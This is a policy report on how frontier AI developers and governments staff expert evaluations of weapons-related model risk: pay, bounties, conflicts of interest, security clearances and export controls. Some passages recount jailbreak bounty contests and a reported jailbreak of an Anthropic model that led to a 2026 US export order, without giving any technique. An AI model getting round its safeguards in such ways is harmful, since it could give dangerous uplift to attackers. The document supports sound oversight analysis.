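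Full-time salaries give a rough idea of what an equally qualified freelancer might expect. OpenAI's salary range for a biosafety specialist works out at $76 to $154 an hour, assuming 40-hour weeks all year. A freelancer would need more than that to cover holidays, insurance and time between projects, though someone with less experience of weapons might accept less.

Bounty sums are public, because developers advertise them to attract entrants:

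- Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, and later up to $25,000 for one that beat its filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the prize was $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten biological and chemical questions answered. The first team to manage it with several prompts would get $10,000.
- In July 2026, OpenAI raised its top biology prize from $25,000 to $50,000. It may also pay smaller sums for partial success.

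These are prizes, and most entrants earn nothing. In one Anthropic bounty, about 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours trying to win up to $15,000, according to VentureBeat, and none got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Even if one person had won the full amount, the average reward across all those hours would have been $5 an hour. In a week-long public challenge that followed, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. An established virologist has little financial reason to enter such a contest, though a skilled jailbreaker who enjoys the challenge may enter anyway.

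A bounty pays entrants only if they show that a safeguard fails, so they have a motive to find flaws rather than overlook them. However, the developer still sets the questions and decides whether an entry has won. Experts on a salary or a contract are paid whatever they find, which removes the motive to exaggerate but may give them one to please whoever is paying them.

### When the developer pays its own judge

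A developer that tests its own model usually chooses the experts, pays them and writes their brief. This can make their report too favourable even if nobody lies. A virologist on contract may soften a borderline judgement in the hope of more work, or may miss a danger by testing only the routes to a weapon that the developer thought of.

Equity gives employees a more direct interest in the result. If an OpenAI specialist concludes that a model has crossed a weapons threshold, the company may have to delay or restrict it, which could lower the value of her shares. She would lose much more if someone used the model in an attack, but that loss is uncertain and probably distant, while the cost of a delay is immediate.

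Developers reply that they also use outsiders. OpenAI argues that third-party assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as additional evidence for the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, adds that outside assessors can use their own methods to test whether a safety conclusion still holds.

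This reply is convincing about the brief, because an assessor who chooses the method can examine what the developer would have left out. It is less convincing about money, because an outside assessor may also want the next contract. Some of OpenAI's terms address this. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI gives assessors funding or subsidised computing, pays them whether or not the results are favourable, and reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. These terms keep OpenAI from directly rewarding a good result, but they do not oblige it to invite a critical assessor back.

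Developers also influence what the public learns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes as outside testers. It said it reported on their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5 before METR approved it.

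How much this matters depends on how much the evaluator needs the client's money. UK AISI can do without it because it is part of the government. SecureBio depends less on developers than it might, because it also has its Coefficient Giving grant and government work. A small firm that relies on red-teaming contracts for its income would find it harder to lose a client. Outsiders can seldom judge how dependent an evaluator is, since developers rarely publish what they pay. Grants may also create bias, because a donor who fears AI-assisted pandemics might prefer to fund researchers who find evidence of danger.

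Paid evaluators do report unwelcome results, as SecureBio did with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI could fix that fault within weeks, so the finding did not set the company back much. A finding that would delay a model for months would be a harder test of evaluators' independence. An even better test would be an experiment in which some experts worked for the developer and others for a neutral body, and all graded the same answers without knowing which company had built the model. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

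### Why the US government struggles to borrow people with equity

American law is much stricter about such interests when the expert works for the government. It is a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances. According to LawAI, the rule also covers the finances of her spouse, an outside employer, or an organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. A virologist at the American testing centre could therefore not help decide how dangerous an OpenAI model was if she held OpenAI shares, which would be part of her pay if she worked at OpenAI.

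Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but this is often impractical. Technology companies commonly pay staff in restricted stock units, which become shares ("vest") in instalments as long as the person stays. LawAI notes that these units count as a potential conflict from the day the employee receives them, even before they vest. Shares in a start-up may be hard to sell, and some companies forbid their sale, according to Semafor's *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump’s Silicon Valley backers joining government*. Federal regulations in the eCFR allow a reasonable period for selling, but few people would give up their holdings for a posting of a few months.

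Another statute, section 209, bars anyone outside the government from paying an official for government work. It was a serious obstacle to Tech Force, a programme that brings technology workers into federal agencies for a year or two. The federal personnel office, OPM, called the question of unvested stock "an existential challenge", since almost anyone it wanted to recruit would have some.

The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), an opinion issued on 3 March, largely removed this obstacle. The department reasoned that the stock was not payment for government service, because the company had awarded it for earlier work and would let it vest on the same schedule for an employee on any other kind of leave. More than twenty companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, were to lend managers to the programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government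 to hire technologists* (2026).

The opinion would help less with testing AI models. It assumes that borrowed staff stay out of every matter affecting their own company and do not make policy. It also assumes a large, publicly traded employer with a varied business, and does not address stock in start-ups. OpenAI was still privately held when the department wrote the opinion. Even if the reasoning extends to OpenAI, a virologist on loan from the company could not assess its models. She might also have to avoid Anthropic's, because a finding that delayed a competitor could benefit OpenAI. A government lawyer would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough to disqualify her. These exclusions might leave her few frontier models to test.

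Some ethics lawyers think the government should not let people who own AI stock advise it on AI. Richard Painter, who advised the White House under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that this would have been "a no-go" during that administration. Fortune (2026) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promised safeguards, such as keeping borrowed staff out of purchasing decisions. That would prevent an obvious abuse, but it would not restrict a virologist judging a weapons risk, because that work involves no purchasing.

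The government can appoint an expert as a "special government employee" if it expects to need that person for no more than 130 days in a year. LawAI points out that the ban on outside pay doesn't prevent special employees from drawing their normal salary from an outside employer. They still can't work on matters that affect their own finances, so the arrangement suits a university virologist without AI shares far better than one employed by an AI developer.

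Some restrictions continue after the expert leaves. Former federal employees, including special government employees, may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part as officials, if the government has a substantial interest in it. A virologist who had helped the centre test a model could still take a job with its developer, but could not represent the developer before the government about that test. According to LawAI, MIT's lawyers interpret the rule more cautiously and warn staff that they may have to avoid the matter entirely when they return to the university. This could severely restrict a scientist whose research concerns the same subject, even after only a few weeks of public service. Enforcement may be uneven. In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, the watchdog CREW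 complained that it was unclear how Tech Force would apply such restrictions when people went back to their companies.

LawAI notes that conflict-of-interest rules for individual officials generally do not cover a contractor's staff, although agencies must still watch for conflicts involving the contracting organisation. SecureBio can therefore work for both the government and OpenAI. When a contractor's advice comes close to making the government's decisions, federal guidance requires the agency to have employees who can assess the work and propose alternatives. An agency that hired a contractor because it had no virologist would struggle to meet this requirement.

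## Who needs a security clearance, and who cannot get one?

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with secret information. Experts who test models for a developer or a nonprofit often don't need one, but the British and American testing centres have required clearances for senior work on chemical and biological weapons. This requirement rules out many capable scientists because of their citizenship, because of where they have lived, or because no employer has put them forward.

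### What secret knowledge adds to an assessment

Governments have studied weapons programmes for decades and kept much of what they learned secret. An assessor who has read those files may know that a well-funded team failed at a step that looks simple in a textbook, and can test the model on that step. Without access, assessors have to infer the limiting step from published work, and may spend weeks testing a model on a step that poses no real obstacle.

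Some answers, for example about nuclear weapons design, are also impossible to check without secret knowledge. Checking them is much like checking a model's recipe for a soft drink whose formula is secret. A food chemist could say whether the recipe would taste good, but only someone who had seen the formula could say whether it was right. That person could not tell outsiders, because even a "yes" would reveal the formula.

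Government assessors must also brief people who work with secrets. CAISI advertised for a senior cybersecurity specialist to relate models' abilities to the tactics of real adversaries, make sure test scenarios reflected high-priority threats, and brief senior officials from several agencies. If an official asks whether a model could help a particular hostile group overcome its current difficulty, the assessor cannot answer without knowing what the intelligence agencies know about the group.

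The UK government's *National security vetting* suggests a further reason, since the highest common level of clearance is also for people who do not handle top-secret material but could do the same degree of damage. A team that finds out exactly what dangerous help a model can give may gain knowledge that could cause such damage, even if it never opens a classified file.

### How much can people do without a clearance?

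RAND's hiring suggests that experts without a security clearance can still do a great deal. In *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Associate*, an advertisement for work on threat models and evaluations of biological risk, RAND preferred US citizens who could obtain a clearance, but required neither citizenship nor the ability to obtain a clearance. It would also consider fully remote work. A foreign virologist whom the American testing centre could not employ could therefore do much the same kind of work at RAND.

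The British government also uses lighter checks for some of its testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest - Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* invites security experts to help test frontier models before release. The institute requires a baseline check of identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record, and strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. It doesn't list either of the two main clearances as a condition, but says some roles may need more vetting.

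There is a good argument that neither the participants in an uplift trial nor its graders need classified information, because the attackers in most threat models have no access to state secrets. Much of the relevant biology is also published in open journals.

The argument is weaker for choosing the tasks, because designers without clearances may pick a procedure that does not limit a real attacker. One or two cleared colleagues could reduce this risk by reviewing the choice of tasks, while people without clearances do the rest of the work. The reviewers could say "test this one instead" without explaining why, although even that would reveal something to a sharp listener.

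### The two British levels, SC and DV

Security Check (SC) lets people work regularly with SECRET material and see TOP SECRET material occasionally under supervision. Developed Vetting (DV) is for frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. For SC, officials check criminal records, credit history and Security Service (MI5) files. For DV, they also review the applicant's finances in full, conduct a long interview and talk to referees.

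People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* explains that the agency returns any application without a registered sponsor, normally the employer. A university virologist who would like to help the government therefore cannot get cleared in advance. UK AISI does not expect applicants to have a clearance and sponsors successful candidates who need one. This follows a general rule in the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) that departments should not expect applicants to hold a clearance already unless a post is both short-term and urgent.

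The DV interview may put some scientists off. It can last several hours and cover family, debts, sexual history, beliefs, and alcohol and drug use, according to the UK government's *DV* guidance for applicants. The guidance acknowledges that the interview can be intrusive and advises people not to resign from their current job until they have a decision. That is sensible, because under the Cabinet Office policy a job applicant who fails vetting may never learn the reason and, unlike existing staff, cannot appeal through the vetting system.

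### UK AISI's adverts give different rules

The AI Security Institute has published several inconsistent sets of conditions. The table compares four job adverts or open invitations with the institute's general careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

| Post | Clearance | Residence in the UK | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist (deadline September 2026) | SC as a condition of appointment, and DV as well | Normally the past 5 years for SC; around 10 years for DV | Not reserved for UK nationals |
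| Senior software engineer, Chem-Bio team | SC as a condition of appointment; DV possible | Normally the past 5 years for SC; around 10 years for DV | UK nationals only, including dual nationals |
| Any post in the Chem-Bio team (November 2026) | DV as a condition of appointment | At least 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 months in a row | Not reserved for UK nationals |
| Posts in the cyber team | Baseline check; eligibility for a counter-terrorist check strongly preferred | No period given | Not reserved for UK nationals |
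| General careers page | Depends on the role | Usually 2 years or more for SC; 10 or more for DV | Almost any for technical roles |

A copy of another AI Security Institute advert, from February 2026, gives yet another combination: two years for SC and around five for DV.

These differences would affect who is eligible. Suppose a British virologist worked in Boston from November 2021 to November 2025 and then came home. By November 2026 she would have lived in the UK for six of the last ten years, which meets the residence rule in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest - Chem Bio*. She would fall well short under the rules in the advert for a virologist, because she would have spent only one of the past five years in the country. A French colleague who moved to London in November 2020 would also have six years of residence. He would meet the rule in the expression of interest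 and the five-year norm for SC, but not the ten years that the institute elsewhere calls typical for DV.

The AI Security Institute considers only UK nationals for the engineering post advertised in *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, although it did not set this condition for the virologist on the same team. It gives no reason, but the engineer may need wider access because he or she would build the platform on which all the team's projects run. Such restrictions are unusual. According to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days".

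Official guidance does not settle which residence rule is right. The current description of clearance levels gives no number of years and lets the department responsible for a post decide which clearance the post needs. The Cabinet Office policy of 2018 gave a range of three to ten years, depending on the level, so that officials would have enough of a record in Britain to check. It added that too little time in the country is "not necessarily a bar". The ten years in the adverts are therefore best read as a norm with exceptions. The Alan Turing Institute treated them that way in June 2026, when it asked applicants for a post requiring DV eligibility to confirm ten years' residence or explain where they had lived and why. It also asked for their nationality at birth.

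UK AISI's expression of interest differs in setting a firm minimum for DV applicants. That minimum is easier to meet than the ten-year norm for people who have worked abroad, as many good virologists have. But the expression of interest also makes DV a condition of appointment for everyone on the team. The virologist role in the September advert required only SC for appointment, so the successful candidate could perhaps have started work while the deeper checks went on.

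### The American centre wanted people who were already cleared

US rules exclude more people. CAISI employs only citizens, so even long-term permanent residents cannot join its staff. LawAI points out that security clearances are also restricted to citizens, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the country.

In spring 2026, CAISI's advertisement for a senior post, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, required a current TS/SCI clearance as well as citizenship. TS/SCI combines Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that agencies divide into compartments and show only to people approved for each one. The centre set the same condition for its senior cybersecurity post, and explained that the duties of both jobs required "immediate access to classified intelligence".

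The biologist also needed at least a year's experience working on chemical and biological security evaluations of AI systems. Few people probably had both this experience and a clearance. Many of those who have evaluated frontier models for biological risk did so at companies and nonprofits, where they didn't need a clearance. Many cleared biologists work in defence or intelligence and have never tested a language model. The most likely candidates were staff of the national laboratories, research centres such as RAND, or the few agencies that already did this work. NIST advertised both posts under a special hiring power for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", and the clearance requirement made the shortage worse.

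The centre's position is understandable, because an uncleared biologist might wait a year to read the intelligence the job depends on, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only seven weeks after Opus 5.5. UK AISI instead accepts the delay. It chooses scientists first, sponsors their clearance and makes their appointment conditional on getting it.

### How long clearances take

LawAI found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and that TS/SCI can take from six months to more than a year. ClearanceJobs' more recent *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives slightly shorter times of 60 to 150 days for most Secret clearances and 120 to 240 days for Top Secret investigations. However, these figures cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases for contractors' staff, and they leave out some of the waiting, such as queues for polygraph tests. ClearanceJobs reports that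 many candidates for Top Secret still wait six months to a year or longer. A scientist with foreign relatives and several jobs abroad is more likely than most to face a long wait.

A long-running reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 has reduced the backlog, partly by checking cleared people continuously instead of reinvestigating them every few years. Progress has been uneven across agencies. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had tentative offers but no start date. CISA recruits from the same pool of security experts as the testing centres, and some of these candidates may well take other jobs while they wait.

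Officials hope that AI will speed up clearances. An official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most American background investigations, says the agency uses AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The "months to hours" in the headline therefore probably describes particular steps in a check, not the whole wait for a clearance.

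British times are harder to establish. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* gives targets of 25 days for SC and 95 days for DV, each to be met in 85 per cent of cases. In April 2022 only 7 per cent of DV cases met the target. The service has evidently recovered. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) reports that the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026 that it was meeting its targets, though he declined to give detailed times. If the DV target has not changed, a British virologist seeking DV can expect to wait about three months, compared with six months to a year for an American seeking TS/SCI.

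### Drug use

Past drug use can disqualify people from an American security clearance, and LawAI warns that the standards also discourage people from applying. It expects the greatest loss of candidates in places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common and many AI experts live. California allows adults to buy cannabis, but federal agencies apply federal standards. Both of the American centre's senior posts required a drug test and made the holder subject to further testing.

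LawAI proposes that agencies ask about a shorter period of a candidate's past, or grant more waivers to people whose expertise is critical and who pose little risk. Investigators ask about drugs because a hidden habit can expose someone to blackmail. That risk is much greater for current, concealed use than for drugs a candidate used openly at university, so asking about a shorter period would keep most of the protection.

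### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that moved the assessment of frontier models towards a classified process led by security agencies. The order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). Until then, the government had relied heavily on CAISI, the testing centre at the civilian standards agency NIST, where staff could do part of the work in the open. CAISI still describes itself as the industry's main point of contact for testing, but it has stopped publishing reports on models.

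Even the quickest Secret clearances in ClearanceJobs' range take twice as long as those 30 days, so an agency that discovers it needs a particular toxicologist when a new model arrives cannot clear her before the model is released. In practice, if the process is classified, the agency can use only people the government has already cleared, usually for some other purpose.

Secrecy lets assessors compare a model's answers with intelligence about actual weapons programmes and record their findings without creating an information hazard for the public. But it also means that fewer scientists can check their reasoning, and a developer with no cleared staff may learn that its model has a problem without learning what the problem is. It is hard to judge how well the government has handled these difficulties because, according to The Information, it was still refusing to release information about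 the framework in early November.

### Nuclear weapons provide the precedent

Anthropic and the US government had already found a way to work together despite this barrier. From April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, tested Claude models in a secure environment. The staff had the clearances and weapons knowledge to judge the answers, which Anthropic had neither the data nor the authority to do itself.

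The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about power stations or medicine. Officials had written the list so that engineers without clearances could use it, and the engineers never needed to see the secret information behind it. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the agency and Anthropic used the list to build a filter that sorted 96 per cent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests.

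This arrangement would be harder to repeat in biology. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the government employs most of the people who understand it. Knowledge of viruses is spread across thousands of universities and hospitals, so a cleared government team would lack much of the relevant expertise. The arrangement would probably work better for narrow questions on which governments hold special knowledge, such as why past weapons programmes failed.

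### Three proposed remedies

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of cleared experts, who would have job protection similar to that of military reservists. The corps would solve the problem of the 30 days for its members. But it would need political support and money, and the government would have to investigate many people it might never use, which could lengthen the queue for everyone else. A company may also refuse to release its best biosecurity expert while its own model is causing alarm. Finally, the corps is meant for crises, whereas testing every new frontier model is routine work that would soon use up the 130 days a year LawAI has in mind for each member.

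Interim clearances would be quicker to introduce. An agency grants one after initial checks and lets the person start while the full investigation continues. If investigators later find something serious, the agency can withdraw the clearance, but the person will still know what they have read. Agencies are therefore likely to be most cautious about giving interim access to the compartmented intelligence that CAISI's senior posts required. In a milder British version, departments may appoint someone conditionally after a risk assessment while vetting continues. LawAI also wants agencies to accept each other's clearances more readily, which carries less risk because the investigation is already complete.

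The government could instead buy the work from contractors whose staff are already cleared. LawAI's interviewees estimated that an agency with an existing contract can order a piece of work within a few weeks, or one to two months at most. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, so the agency has to do it before it knows which model it will need to test. LawAI also suggests paying experts a retainer to be available immediately. Its main reservation is that a handful of companies dominate several relevant fields, which weakens competition. Some of the best contractors also work for the developers whose models they would judge.

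None of these remedies would help a scientist who is not a US citizen. She can still work for a nonprofit or a developer, but not always on the newest models. In June 2026, a separate government order temporarily barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

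## When do export controls keep a foreign expert from testing a model?

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to another country. They rarely stop a foreign expert from testing a model, because they do not cover public information and most of the science in these tests is public. A licence may be needed to show the expert unpublished details about a pathogen, chemical or hacking tool on a control list. A government can also restrict a particular model, as the United States did for 18 days in June 2026.

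### What passes between the expert and the developer

The law might control three parts of a test: the model, the technical information people put into the test, and the model's answers. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer usually keeps on its own servers. Testers normally send it questions over the internet and never receive the file. The technical information includes questions, marking guides and threat models. The answers may contain the same kind of detail as a laboratory manual.

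Whether sharing information counts as an export also depends on who receives it. A foreign scientist in Boston who explains her work to American colleagues exports nothing, because the information stays in the country and reaches only Americans. But her colleagues may be exporting their marking guide if they show it to her.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, include a rule on deemed exports. Under section 734.13, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. If an engineer in Ohio tells a German visitor how to build a controlled machine tool, the law treats that as an export to Germany. Wilful violations can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, so companies tend to be cautious.

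A "foreign person" is anyone except a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder), a refugee or a person with asylum, so someone on a work visa is a foreign person. Only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence matters under the EAR, but the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control technical data about weapons, cover every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. If a virologist was born a Chinese citizen and now has only French citizenship, giving her controlled information is an export to France under the EAR, but to both France and China under the ITAR. The State Department generally refuses licences for China.

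### Which rules cover which subjects

| Field | Commerce Department rules (EAR) | Other US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Technology for developing or producing listed pathogens, toxins and certain equipment | ITAR, for agents that someone has modified to make them more harmful as weapons |
| Chemistry | Technology for listed weapons precursors and certain production equipment | ITAR, for chemical warfare agents |
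| Cybersecurity | Technology for developing "intrusion software", and tools that create, deliver or control it | ITAR, for some tools built for military use |
| Nuclear | Some dual-use equipment and related technology | Atomic Energy Act, for weapons design; Energy Department rules, for civil nuclear technology |

The EAR also require a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows they are for a chemical or biological weapon. Cybersecurity experts have more freedom than the table suggests. The controls on intrusion technology don't apply to technology shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and a standing exception allows many other transfers to friendly countries without a licence.

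The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons data secret from the start, so an export licence alone does not let a foreign expert see them. Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations covers unclassified help with civil nuclear technology, including help given to foreigners in the United States. It authorises much of this help in advance for countries such as France, but requires specific permission for the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment.

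### Published science is exempt, but confidential tests may not be

The EAR do not apply to published information. They also exempt technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, if the researchers intend to publish the technology and have not accepted secrecy restrictions. The ITAR have a similar exemption, but only for research at accredited American universities and colleges. A foreign postdoctoral researcher can therefore do much virology research at an American university without an export licence.

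The exemption for fundamental research fits model testing poorly because developers and nonprofits keep test questions confidential, partly to avoid creating information hazards. If an expert puts an unpublished laboratory finding into a question that nobody intends to publish, she probably cannot rely on the exemption. Keeping questions confidential can therefore make it more likely that colleagues need a licence to discuss the test.

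Information does not need a licence just because it is confidential, however. For most listed items, the EAR control only the technology "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list. General skill at growing cells or diagnosing a failed experiment usually falls outside that definition, even when the experiment involves a dangerous virus. Much of the tacit knowledge that assessors want to test is general skill of this kind.

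### British and European rules on technical assistance

Britain has no general rule on deemed exports. Under the Export Control Order 2008, people need a licence to give technical assistance to someone abroad if they know, or the government has told them, that the assistance may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. The order also covers technology transfers within the UK if the supplier knows the technology is for such a weapon abroad. Staff at UK AISI can therefore normally discuss a listed pathogen with a French colleague in London without a British export licence. If the information came from the United States and is subject to the EAR, American law treats the conversation as a "deemed reexport" to France, though exceptions cover many nationals of close allies.

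EU Regulation 2021/821 defines technical assistance to include advice, training and passing on working skills, even by telephone. Under Article 8, a provider needs authorisation to assist with listed items if a national authority has warned that the items may be for weapons of mass destruction. Providers who know of such a purpose must notify the authority. The rule also covers help that EU residents give to visitors from outside the EU, but exempts public information, basic research and assistance to the United States, Britain and several other countries. A virologist in Lyon could therefore advise an American developer without authorisation under Article 8. If she emailed the developer unpublished technology for a listed item, that would be an ordinary export, and she would have to check whether a general licence covered it.

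### The order of 12 June 2026

These rules all concern technical information, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict access to a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were a single model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

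The government acted because of a jailbreak. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable's safeguards that might help attackers. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model showed how to exploit a flaw. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

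Outsiders could not judge who was right because the government had not published its technical evidence. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked for the red-team reports behind the decision and the names of any contractors or outside evaluators who worked on them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

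The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and to report malicious use. Steptoe says the Commerce Department's AI laboratory, presumably CAISI, tested a new safety filter.

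### Was access to the model an export?

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. The department often sends such letters about chip shipments to China, but this one was broader than any before it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

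*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it found no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person in the world.

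Both grounds assume that using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when it wrote to Anthropic. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

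Another problem was that the EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name any such item. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API lets other software use the model.) Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running and argued the point in court, but it would have risked severe penalties.

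Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on whether the department exceeded its powers, so it could try the same approach again.

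### A French virologist in Boston

Suppose a French virologist works at a Boston hospital on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for specialists. A developer asks her to write test questions about a virus on the control list and to grade an unreleased model's answers. She has never been a citizen of any other country, and no special order covers the model.

The expert's visa may be the first obstacle, because it lets her work only for the employer that sponsored it. To hire her, the developer would have to file its own petition and state on the form whether it needs an export licence to share technology with her. It would then have to consider export controls separately for each step of her job.

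| Step | What changes hands | Might someone need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer briefs her | She sees sample questions, a marking guide and a threat model | Yes, if they contain unpublished technology specific to the virus |
| She writes questions | The developer's staff learn what she knows | Not if all the readers are US citizens or permanent residents; perhaps if another reader is on a visa |
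| She questions the model | She can use the model but does not receive its weights | Not under the opinions of 2009 to 2014; yes, if the government sends a letter like that of 12 June |
| She grades the answers | She reads text that the model has written | Perhaps, if an answer contains unpublished technology specific to the virus |
| She finishes the grading in Paris | The answers leave the United States | On the same grounds, as an ordinary export to France |

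Grading is the hardest step to plan for. The developer is testing whether the model will produce dangerous technical detail, so it cannot be sure beforehand what the foreign expert will read. An answer that repeats a published method needs no licence. The EAR contain no specific rule for a new method that the model generates, and a cautious lawyer might treat it as unpublished technology. The risk is greatest when she tests a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The developer could apply for a licence in advance, or have an American virologist read the answers first and pass on only those that are clearly safe to share. The second option is quicker but requires two scarce experts instead of one.

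With a green card, she would no longer be a foreign person, and none of these steps inside the United States would be a deemed export. Even without one, American rules are lighter for her on many chemical and biological items because she is a French citizen and France belongs to the Australia Group, whose governments coordinate their controls on such items. If the questions concerned an agent modified as a weapon, the stricter ITAR could apply. If they covered only general laboratory problems, she could probably do the whole job without a licence.

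An organisation with many foreign testers must repeat this analysis for each one. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach a restricted model, including through connected software. Employers cannot avoid this work by hiring only citizens, because federal law forbids them to reject refugees and many permanent residents for lacking citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

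### How the order affected foreign evaluators

UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic. Under the order, almost everyone at the institute would have needed an American licence to use the model again. The exemption of 26 June probably did not cover them, since Anthropic described the approved users of Mythos 5 as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Nobody appears to have documented a test that a foreign evaluator had to cancel, and a gap of less than three weeks may have done little harm to work that was mostly complete.

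Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to both models. Any who studied misuse could not have tested the reported jailbreak on Fable 5, the model that had caused the alarm, unless the government made an exception.

The longer-term effect is uncertainty about whether foreign experts will get access to new models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it first limited access to about 20 organisations at the government's request. According to Steptoe, the list was not public and nobody could apply to join it. A foreign evaluator could therefore be left out without any export order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know whether the government's unpublished framework for new models prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access it relies on to test American models.

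### Is nationality a good test of trust?

There are serious reasons to consider an expert's nationality. Governments can pressure their own citizens, or relatives who still live in their home country, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American courts also have little power over someone who has moved back to an uncooperative country. Checking a passport takes minutes rather than the months a security clearance can take. These reasons are strongest for citizens of a few hostile states who would see unpublished weapons details.

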